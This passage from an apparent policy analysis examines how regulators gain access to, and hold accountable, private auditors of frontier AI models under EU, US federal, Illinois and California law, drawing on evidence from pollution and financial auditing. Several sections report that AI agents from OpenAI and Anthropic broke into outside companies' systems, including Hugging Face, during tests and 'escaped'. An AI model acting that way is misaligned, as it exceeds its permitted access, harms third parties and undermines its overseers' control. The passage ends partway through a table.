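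Regulators receive two documents from the developer. The first is its safety framework, which it must provide unredacted within five business days of adopting or updating it. The second is a Model Report for each model, normally due by the time the developer puts the model on the European market. The developer uses this report to describe its evaluations and safeguards and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It may redact the report only where national security law requires it to, not to protect trade secrets. The public gets at most a summary of either document.

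The developer must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in the Model Report, and supply more if the AI Office asks. If the invented filter test had been one of these evaluations, five transcripts chosen at random from its 50 would have had about a 65% chance of including at least one of the nine failures. An official could use the five transcripts to see how hard the requests were and decide whether to ask for the rest, but couldn't use them to estimate a failure rate.

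Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test their models, unless a proper search finds nobody qualified or the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process. The evaluators test for particular risks and don't have to check whether the company followed its own framework, so their work falls short of an audit.

The AI Office has a weaker claim to external evaluators' reports than to the developer's own. A developer must include any available external reports in its Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. A contract between developer and evaluator could therefore keep some of the most independent evidence out of an otherwise unredacted Model Report. The Model Report must still describe the access that external evaluators received, unless the evaluators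 tell the AI Office themselves, so officials should learn about serious limits on the evaluators' work.

### The Commission's own access

The Commission can request more information than developers commit to providing under the Code. Article 91 of the AI Act, quoted in RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, lets it request a developer's legally required documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. This power also covers developers that haven't signed the Code. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

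Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the provider's answers aren't sufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which took effect in August, lets the Commission request source code, model weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, had stressed in its comments on a draft that depth of access affects how rigorous an evaluation can be.

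The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging where necessary to protect the evaluation, which would help keep the test questions from leaking. However, neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation expressly requires the developer to preserve a snapshot of the model.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. In judging their independence, it must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, or at least make them harder to hire, because they usually work with the companies they would be examining.

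The AI Act and the DSA therefore leave different gaps in what the Commission can see. Under the DSA, it receives a private auditor's complete report and can demand the auditor's records. Under the AI Act, it can test the model itself rather than rely on an outsider's results, but it can use Article 91 to demand information only from developers. If an external evaluator ran 80 tests and reported 50, the Commission could ask the developer for any logs it had, but couldn't use Article 91 to get the evaluator's own. It could still detect a poor evaluation if its own tests gave very different results.

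#### Trade secrets

Under Article 78 of the AI Act, officials must protect the confidential information they obtain, including source code (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. According to a critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), this favours companies, because the Act doesn't define "strictly necessary" and a company can often obstruct access just by claiming that something is secret.

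A developer could use the phrase to delay a request. But the confidentiality duty mostly limits what officials do with secrets they already hold, and Article 92 has no exemption for trade secrets. Under the implementing regulation, which came a year after the critique, the Commission can make a company justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every cut once it has opened formal proceedings. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

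### The first four months

The Commission has so far used the lightest of these powers. In late August 2026, within a month of gaining them, it sent its first requests for information. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies received one. Most of the requests concerned copyright and training data. A separate set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, monitoring and external evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

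Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission asked these developers what access they give external evaluators and how they follow up on the evaluators' safety recommendations. Both questions are useful for judging an evaluation without seeing its working papers.

In an October interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both companies had disclosed that their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission is planning formal proceedings against them, possibly in December, though a spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

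The companies may dispute how far the Act reaches. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but would once a model escaped and affected the EU market. If so, the Commission might have no right to examine a dangerous internal model until after something had gone wrong. A private auditor whose contract covered the whole company could examine it earlier.

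By early December, the Commission had not announced an evaluation of its own under Article 92. In September, it was still building secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Staffing could also be a constraint. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

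OpenAI will soon come under both laws. In August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, and OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. One of these duties is an annual audit. Under the delegated regulation's timetable, the auditor should finish the first report by about the end of 2027, just before the Illinois audits begin, and the Commission will be entitled to all of it. But the audit will cover OpenAI's duties for ChatGPT under the DSA, such as those on illegal content and the protection of minors. The auditor won't have to examine how OpenAI protects its model weights or what its unreleased models can do.

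## How does access make a private auditor answerable?

An official can read every page of a poor audit and still be unable to do anything about the auditor. To hold the auditor to account, the oversight body has to:

1. see the work
2. recognise that something is wrong with it
3. show that the auditor was at fault, and not just the developer
4. impose a consequence that the auditor cares about

If the oversight body can't do one of these, the other three have little effect on the auditor. For example, the European Commission will be able to read a complete audit of ChatGPT and can fine the audit firm for misleading officials, but it can't fine the firm for careless work.

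The third step is easy to overlook. Suppose someone gets past the weapons filter in the invented example and uses the model to plan an attack. The auditor might have reported that most of its own requests got through, and the developer might have ignored the warning. The auditor might have seen the failures and left them out of its report. Or the developer might have given the auditor a stricter filter than the one it gave its customers.

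The redacted report could look much the same in all these cases. An official with the full report could tell whether the auditor gave a warning. If the auditor didn't, the official would need the test logs to find out whether it saw any failures, and the developer's records to find out which filter was running. Even an auditor deceived by the developer may deserve some blame, because a careful one would have checked the version.

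### A simple model of deterrence

Suppose an auditor gains G from a lenient audit, mostly in future contracts. The oversight body inspects the audit with probability p. An inspection exposes the failing, and ties it to the auditor, with probability d. The auditor then suffers a sanction worth S. A lenient audit pays when

G > p × d × S

The following numbers are purely illustrative. The gain is $2 million and the sanction is $20 million.

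| What the oversight body can see | d | Expected cost of leniency if it inspects one audit in four | Expected cost if it inspects every audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted report | 0.1 | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Full report | 0.3 | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| Full report and working papers | 0.6 | $3 million | $12 million |

If the oversight body inspects one audit in four, the auditor profits from leniency unless d is at least 0.4, so only access to the working papers deters it. If the body inspects every audit, which is feasible with so few frontier developers, access to the full report is enough to deter leniency, while access to the redacted report leaves the auditor indifferent between leniency and rigor.

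More frequent inspection can therefore partly make up for shallower access. But d is an average over many kinds of failing, and it is zero for some of them. An official could read the full report on the weapons filter every year and never learn about the 30 requests the auditor left out.

The sanction matters as much as the access. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of $745,000. A fine of that size wouldn't outweigh a $2 million gain even if the auditor were certain to get caught. Delay also weakens a sanction. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $20 million payable in ten years is worth about $7.7 million today, so the expected cost in the bottom row with one inspection in four would fall from $3 million to about $1.2 million.

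Inspectors can also blame an honest auditor by mistake. If they do this with probability f, honesty has an expected cost too, and leniency pays when G > p × (d − f) × S. With working papers, one inspection in four and f = 0.2, the right-hand side is exactly $2 million, so almost no deterrent remains. Evidence that clears honest auditors therefore deters leniency as much as evidence that catches lenient ones.

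#### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that auditors weigh the penalty for leniency against its benefits. But many lenient auditors probably believe their own conclusions, having spent months with a client's staff and come to trust them. A large penalty might make such an auditor seek a second opinion, but it won't do much if the auditor sees no problem.

The gain is also hard to quantify because it includes more than fees. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, METR used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's models came to attack the AI company Hugging Face. That is about the price of an AAL-1 audit. An evaluator that needs such credits could lose them by offending the company that supplies them, though this doesn't suggest that METR went easy on OpenAI.

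The terms on the right-hand side depend on each other. An auditor that faces ruin will fight harder, and officials will want stronger evidence before they ruin it, so a higher S may lower d. Small auditors also can't pay large fines. A nonprofit with $5 million in the bank loses the same amount whether the fine is $5 million or $50 million.

Finally, penalties encourage whatever inspectors can check, which may be good paperwork rather than good testing. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to meet a legal requirement. O'Shaughnessy added that this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company.

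### Illinois punishes only developers

The Illinois Act penalizes only developers. A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done, publish a compliant report, or follow its own safety framework. The Act names no penalty for an auditor that does poor work or signs a false report. Auditors also need no licence or registration, so the state has none to revoke. Considering this Act alone, S in the model is therefore zero.

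The Act leaves existing duties and remedies under other laws in place, so the state might be able to pursue a fraudulent auditor under general fraud law. The developer could sue the auditor for breach of contract, but has little reason to if the report is flattering. People harmed by a model can't sue anyone for violating the Act, because it creates no private right of action.

The Attorney General might also be able to put pressure on a bad auditor by penalising its client. The Act penalises a developer that fails to have an audit performed "as required", and the requirements include following generally accepted auditing standards. The state could argue that a sham audit doesn't count. This would at least give developers a reason to avoid the worst auditors, but the state would have to prove that the audit was a sham, probably starting from a redacted report.

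The Act's penalties may even give a developer more reason to want a lenient auditor, without changing the auditor's own risk. An auditor that reports a serious departure from the developer's framework gives the Attorney General most of what is needed for a case against its client.

### The FRONTIER Act threatens the licence

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives treats its two kinds of auditor very differently. Ordinary compliance auditors are in much the same position as in Illinois. They need no licence, and the fines for breaking the section that covers them (up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues) apply only to developers.

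IVOs do need a licence, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke it on finding any of the following:

- the plan of methods that the IVO submitted with its application was materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work
- a change compromised its independence from the AI industry
- its methods had become obsolete
- it had broken its other duties under the section on IVOs
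- models it verified failed to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation"

The requirement to follow the plan helps with the second step, recognising a failing. Although the field has no accepted auditing standards, officials can compare the plan with the working papers. If an IVO promised to write its own test requests and officials find from the logs that the developer supplied 80% of them, they can recognise the failing without settling what good practice is. The bill also provides for expert panels to advise on revoking licences.

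The last ground on the list is the most ambitious, because officials only have to find that the model wasn't safe enough, even if the IVO's work contained no mistake. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure came from the developer's inaction and not from its own assessment.

This rule attributes responsibility well when the developer ignored a warning, but less well when the developer deceived the IVO. If the developer gave the IVO a specially strict version of the filter to test, the IVO couldn't have reported the weakness in the real one. Under a literal reading of the rule, it would still lose its licence, like an IVO that hid the results. A careful IVO that missed a weakness nobody knew how to detect would lose its licence too. To protect themselves, IVOs might report every weakness they could think of,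 which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

Officials could also find it hard to prove that a model wasn't safe enough. The bill's test is whether the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and competent people could easily disagree about that unless a catastrophe had already happened.

#### No fine for a bad assessment

The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in a report, but it sets no fine for doing so. The fines in the section on IVOs apply only to developers. Elsewhere, the bill could fine an IVO only for knowingly helping a developer violate an emergency order to restrict a model. Lying to federal officials can be a crime under general federal law, so a dishonest IVO might still face prosecution, though a lazy one wouldn't.

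Losing the licence could be a severe punishment for a firm that does only IVO work, but it would hurt a large accounting firm much less if IVO work were a small part of its business. A subcontractor apparently needs no licence, so it has none to lose, although the main IVO remains fully responsible for the assessment. The bill also doesn't expressly stop the partner who signed a bad report from doing the same job at another IVO.

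Revocation is also a blunt penalty. The bill lets the Under Secretary make rules on when an IVO must take corrective action, so milder measures are possible for lesser faults. But if there are only three IVOs, revoking one licence removes a third of them and could leave a developer with nobody to hire. An official might well avoid making a finding that requires revocation. According to Scholl, governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left.

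#### Almost no lawsuits

The bill would also make a licensed IVO immune from claims for loss resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost a billion dollars in a cyberattack could not recover any of it from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied.

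Some protection is defensible. A small IVO couldn't pay for a catastrophe anyway, and might not find an insurer willing to cover it. Without immunity, perhaps few competent organisations would apply for a licence. But this version of immunity also covers careless IVOs, when it could have been limited to those that had taken reasonable care.

Victims would also struggle to get evidence. They couldn't obtain the IVO's documents through the courts until the court had ruled on any request by the IVO to dismiss the case. The bill's public-records exemption also rules out a freedom-of-information request. A victim would therefore have to plausibly allege wilful misconduct without seeing the working papers, which are probably the only place evidence of it would appear.

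The federal government would be almost the only body able to hold an IVO to account for a poor assessment, so its access to the working papers matters more than it would if private plaintiffs could also sue. Compliance auditors don't have an IVO's immunity, so victims could sue them under ordinary law if they could persuade a court that the auditor owed them a duty of care.

### California can strike auditors off

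Under the text of AB 1405 published by CalMatters, a violation is grounds for removing an AI auditor from the state's registry and referring it to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Violations include failing to use independent judgement and assigning people without the necessary skills, so a careless audit could well qualify. The bill sets no fine, but from 2029 nobody may sell audits of compliance with California law without registering, so removal would at least end that part of an auditor's business.

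Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable opportunity to contest the decision or "cure" the problem. This is fair to an auditor that made an honest mistake, but it could also weaken the penalty for deliberate violations. If a firm that tested for only two days can keep its registration by finishing the job later, its penalty is roughly the cost of the work it skipped. The agency decides how a cure works, so it could treat deliberate violations more severely.

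The agency must keep misconduct reports for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years, and share them with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. A vague complaint that may prove nothing on its own would be harder to dismiss if four other employees had made similar ones.

IVO designation is voluntary under SB 813, according to the chaptered text on the legislation tracker GovBuddy. The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must take account of conflicts of interest, failures to follow appropriate standards, cybersecurity lapses, poor records, misrepresentation, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. An IVO that loses its designation can still sell audits if it stays on the registry, so it loses only the extra business that the designation brought in.

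SB 813 could also bring audits before the courts. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive, so the plaintiff has a reason to ask for the auditor's file and challenge the quality of the work. The original bill would have given plaintiffs much less opportunity to do this. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), that version would have given civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model that a designated private body had certified. This immunity would have made a lenient certificate very valuable to a developer.

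### Duties to report danger

An auditor may find a risk too urgent to wait for the final report. Under the FRONTIER Act, if an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. Disobeying the order carries fines of up to $10 million a day. An IVO may also choose to refer a developer's violations of the section on IVOs to the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general.

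A duty to report makes the auditor easier to judge as well as the developer, because keeping quiet about a danger is itself a breach. The auditor can no longer excuse its silence by saying it was planning to mention the danger in the next report, and an IVO that keeps quiet can lose its licence. However, the 72 hours begin only when the IVO makes its determination, so a lenient IVO can avoid the duty by never making one. Officials would need the emails, interview notes and test logs to show that the IVO knew of the danger.

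The threshold is also high, since a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. An IVO that had found the break-ins probably wouldn't have had to make a 72-hour referral. At most, it might have had to send one of the bill's seven-day updates.

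Illinois auditors have no duty to report danger to the state. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. An auditor that disagreed with the developer about whether an incident was serious could tell the developer, but a confidentiality agreement might stop it from telling anyone else. The auditors of smaller developers under the FRONTIER Act would be in a similar position.

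California doesn't fill this gap. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employee who reports that the auditor has broken that law, but not one who reports that the developer's model is dangerous. An employee who thought the auditor had covered up the danger could report that as the auditor's misconduct. But if the auditor had described the danger accurately in a confidential report and the developer had done nothing, AB 1405 wouldn't protect an employee who reported the danger.

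One argument against broad duties to report is that employees may say less to an auditor who might quickly tell the government, and developers may show auditors only what the law requires. A narrow duty limits this problem. The auditor could still have a right, but not a duty, to report lesser dangers, which would require little more than a rule that confidentiality agreements can't prevent such reports.

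### How access protects an honest auditor

A careful auditor can benefit from inspection. Suppose the auditor reported that the filter was leaky and the developer ignored the warning. If only the redacted report is available after an attack, the public reads, under the auditor's name, that the filter works broadly as described. The auditor may be unable to defend itself without breaking its confidentiality agreement. If an oversight body has the full report on file, its officials already know that the auditor gave the warning, and when.

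An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have a stronger reason to want good records, because it has to prove its own defence. It would need to show what it found, that it recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer didn't carry it out. An IVO that had let the developer keep all its notes could struggle to do this, although the bill requires both to keep copies.

Access can also help an auditor resist pressure from a client before anything goes wrong. When a client pushes for a softer conclusion, the auditor can reply that an official will read the logs and ask why the conclusion doesn't match them. This is easier to say than "we disagree", and it doesn't accuse the client of anything. The reply works only if the client believes an official will read the logs.

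However, showing that an auditor was right doesn't make the public safer if the developer still ignores the auditor. The FRONTIER Act requires the developer to describe how it will respond to an IVO's recommendations, but doesn't clearly penalise it for failing to carry them out. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and promotes it to legislators, wants the bill to give the government more tools to make companies close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

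### Will auditors compete to be lenient?

Scholl argues that a licence won't keep auditors strict if they compete for clients, because an auditor's best strategy is then to meet the government's minimum requirements and otherwise compete on speed and price. Scholl cites the credit-rating business before the 2008 crash, when banks could shop for a rating even though the agencies had government approval. The penalties took about a decade to arrive and never threatened the agencies' survival, while an agency that refused to give banks the ratings they wanted would have lost market share immediately.

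Scholl doesn't expect customers to correct this. People buying a building usually want strict fire inspections because their own building might burn down. But a customer buying access to an AI model bears only a small part of the risk that it helps a stranger make a weapon, and may see a lightly audited model as one with more features.

Scholl was criticising an earlier version of Fathom's proposal, under which developers could volunteer to take part in return for some protection from liability. The FRONTIER Act makes assessment compulsory for the largest developers and gives them no such protection. But they can still choose among licensed IVOs, and Scholl's argument depends mainly on that choice.

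Fathom replies that licensing would make private auditors answerable. Its statement on the FRONTIER Act says that competing verifiers would answer for real-world outcomes and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work didn't hold up. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* goes further and says that competition produces a "race to the top" on evaluations. Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, and Hadfield, one of the scholars behind the idea, expect independent verification to become a trusted signal that insurers could use. Insurers would then have a reason to care about the quality of the auditor's work.

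Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also thinks that IVOs would compete on reputation, reinforced by the threat of losing their licence. But his reason is that no developer wants an IVO that is known for being slow or incompetent, or that charges more. Speed and cost are the qualities Scholl worries about. An auditor that spends six weeks trying to break a safeguard is slow and expensive, and its client may not see this as a sign of quality.

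Both sides seem to expect developers to prefer fast, cheap auditors, but they disagree about whether the licence can outweigh that preference. Fathom's reliance on real-world outcomes is the weakest part of its case, because catastrophes are too rare to expose many lenient IVOs. The licence's effect would therefore depend on officials finding poor work before it causes harm. The FRONTIER Act gives them a better chance than the regulators of credit-rating agencies seem to have had, since they would receive a report every six months, could demand the supporting materials and could order a second assessment. Regular use of these powers might shorten Scholl's ten-year delay to one or two years, but Scholl would probably be right if officials only filed the reports.

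One alternative is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. Scholl notes that some people proposed assigning rating agencies at random, but objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to improve AI testing. A pure lottery would do that, but an oversight body could instead give more work to the auditors that did best in its inspections, so that auditors still competed, but for the approval of an official who had read their files.

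LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose its own money, so it would have a direct incentive to assess that risk carefully. This incentive is weaker for the largest disasters, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Insurance could still discipline developers over smaller and more frequent failures, like the break-ins of 2026, for which insurers would soon have some claims data.

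## Does outside inspection make private audits more honest?

No frontier AI audit regime has run long enough to test whether inspecting auditors improves their work. Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028. The evidence comes from other fields, mostly pollution control and financial auditing, with one case from consumer privacy. It suggests that inspection helps, though probably less by itself than alongside other changes to the auditor's incentives.

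### A randomised trial with pollution auditors

The strongest study comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, industrial plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The regulator had the full reports but hardly used them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that officials considered the readings too inaccurate for enforcement, so they reviewed the reports mostly as a formality. Plants chose their own auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). Most of the plants made textiles, and taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant would have cost about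 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were probably skipping measurements and inventing the results.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The other half kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
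- Technicians from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

Near the end of the second year, technicians also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where auditors didn't know this might happen. This let the researchers compare auditors' readings with independent measurements in both groups, which studies of auditing can rarely do.

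The pattern is clearest in the results for dust from boiler chimneys. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Technicians' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the technicians found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, these auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the technicians' readings justified. The new rules cut this gap by about 80%.

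In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from attracting better auditors.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over. More honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where plants expected a serious penalty.

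#### How much was due to re-checking?

The trial can't cleanly isolate the effect of outside inspection, because the researchers introduced the rules as a package and had too few plants to test each part separately. The parts also depend on each other. Even with re-checks, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose them, and an auditor whose readings nobody checked could take the higher fee without reporting more honestly.

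Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, though something else could have changed at the same time.

The other hint bears more directly on inspection. Audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old rules, where the client still chose and paid the auditor, if technicians had recently re-checked the firms' readings. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that re-checking can make auditors more honest even when nothing else changes.

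#### Would it work for AI?

The trial is good evidence that auditors respond to incentives, and that a regulator with full reports can learn very little from them. It supports combining re-checks with independent assignment and payment of auditors more strongly than it supports any one of these measures alone. The FRONTIER Act would adopt only part of this combination, since it would allow repeat assessments of the largest developers but would generally leave them to choose and pay their own assessors.

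Re-checking was also much easier in Gujarat than it would be in AI. The technicians measured a physical quantity at the same spot and with the same equipment as the auditors, and compared it with a legal limit. An AI developer can change a weapons filter within days, and experts may disagree about how to test it. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they had no commercial reason to favour or undermine the auditors, but AI has no such separate group of experts.

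An accuracy bonus would also be harder to set up for AI auditors. The researchers could score a pollution auditor on many readings from several plants. An AI auditor with three clients might have only a few comparable results a year, so its score would depend heavily on luck.

### Auditors that American inspectors couldn't reach

Financial auditing offers a natural comparison between auditors that expect inspection and auditors that don't. Many foreign companies listed in the United States use auditors from their home countries. The PCAOB has to inspect those auditors, but for years legal conflicts and sovereignty objections kept it from doing so in China and some European countries, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections*.

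Investors and regulators could read the audit reports of all these companies, but inspectors could open the auditor's files and question its staff for only some of them. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the value of access to working papers. However, a financial audit report is mostly a short, standard opinion and reveals less than a good AI audit report would.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive (a "going concern" opinion). Their clients reported serious weaknesses in financial controls more often and manipulated their earnings less. The two groups had looked alike before PCAOB inspections began, and the pattern held whether or not the auditor's home country had its own audit regulator.

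These results concern the right to inspect, and an auditor could be subject to inspection without ever having been inspected. *Blind Spots*, a conference paper with the same design, reports similar results for going-concern warnings and control weaknesses, and describes access as "akin to the threat of inspection". An oversight body may therefore benefit somewhat from the right to inspect even if it seldom does so, as long as auditors believe it might.

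The evidence that outside inspection improves audits calls for caution for two main reasons. Governments did not decide at random whether to let inspectors in, and countries that cooperated with the PCAOB may have been tightening their own rules at the same time. The measures of audit quality are also indirect. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia checked several such measures against the deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors had found in individual audits. Some worked as expected, but audits with going-concern opinions, which were expected to be better, had more deficiencies. Some auditors may be using the warning to protect themselves after weak work. An AI auditor could do the same by adding a paragraph about unknown risks to a report based on two days of testing.

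Inspection may also improve work that the inspectors have no authority over. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied companies from 55 countries that had no American listing but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. Their audit quality improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection alone. If AI auditors respond similarly, federal inspection of an IVO could improve the compliance audits it does under state law. That would be more likely if the same people did both the state audits and the federally inspected work.

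#### The dispute over Chinese working papers

China was the most prominent country to refuse access. Its government treated audit working papers as possible state secrets and stopped firms from giving them to foreign regulators. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms for withholding papers, but this didn't lead to regular inspection of their files.

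Congress then put pressure on the auditors' clients. Under a law passed in December 2020, Chinese companies could lose access to American stock markets if the PCAOB was unable to inspect their auditors for three consecutive years. Congress later shortened this period to two years. In August 2022, the PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese government, see complete, unredacted working papers, and interview the auditors' staff.

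Inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and the PCAOB published the first two reports in May 2023. It found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it reviewed at KPMG Huazhen, in mainland China, and in three of the four at PwC's Hong Kong firm. The PCAOB called the results unacceptable but said they were in line with first inspections in other countries.

The results show that serious deficiencies can build up in audits even when the audit reports are public. But eight audits are too few to estimate how common poor work was, particularly as PCAOB inspectors look for risky audits. The results also don't show that Chinese auditors were worse than others had been before their own first inspections.

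The first inspections of AI auditors will probably find a lot of problems, but officials shouldn't assume that every one involves dishonesty. Some will arise because auditors and inspectors disagree about what a good audit is, which is likely when the field has no settled standards.

### What changed when inspections began

American accounting firms used to review each other's work, and the PCAOB replaced this system with public inspections from 2003. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) used share prices to test whether the change made investors trust company accounts more.

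A company's share price usually moves when it announces higher or lower profits than analysts expected. The same surprise should move the price more if investors think the figures are more reliable. Gipper and colleagues measured how strongly prices responded before and after PCAOB inspections began, comparing 4,289 companies that had American auditors with 579 foreign companies that were listed in the United States but whose auditors the PCAOB hadn't yet inspected.

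Share prices' response to earnings surprises rose by almost 20% for companies with inspected auditors, so a surprise that previously moved a share price by 5% would now move it by about 6%. The effect was weak after the PCAOB's limited inspections in 2003 and became clearer after its first full inspections in 2004. Gipper and colleagues found a similar effect among clients of small audit firms. The PCAOB phased in its inspections of these firms over three years, so the researchers could make this comparison without foreign companies and with little overlap with other reforms.

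The study measures what investors believed, which may not match how good the audits were. It also can't separate the effect of inspections from that of the new standards and penalties that came with the PCAOB. Two of the three researchers had held research or advisory roles at the PCAOB, though it didn't fund the study. AI audits have no equivalent of the share-price test, since few people trade on a developer's safety report. A rise in public trust could also be harmful if the audits hadn't improved.

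DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that after inspectors reported more deficiencies in an audit firm's audits of its clients' financial controls, the firm gave more clients a negative opinion. These opinions were generally deserved, so the auditors weren't just becoming more cautious with everyone. Audit fees also rose.

A later version of *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* lists reasons why inspections might have failed. Inspectors don't choose audits at random, so fixing the problems they find may do little for the rest of the firm's work. Better audits also cost more and produce more bad news, and both make a client more likely to dismiss its auditor. Inspections seem to have at least partly outweighed this pressure on auditors.

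This is probably the most encouraging result from finance, because AI auditors face the same pressure. But it depends on auditors having time to learn from their mistakes. A large accounting firm is inspected every year and can apply the findings to hundreds of other audits, while an AI auditor may have only one or two audits in which to apply them before the models it examines have changed completely.

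### What do deficiency rates measure?

The PCAOB's own figures appear to show a dramatic recent improvement. An audit counts as deficient here if the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, reported the following rates for the six largest firms, from reports published in August 2026:

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
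|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Big Four combined** | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
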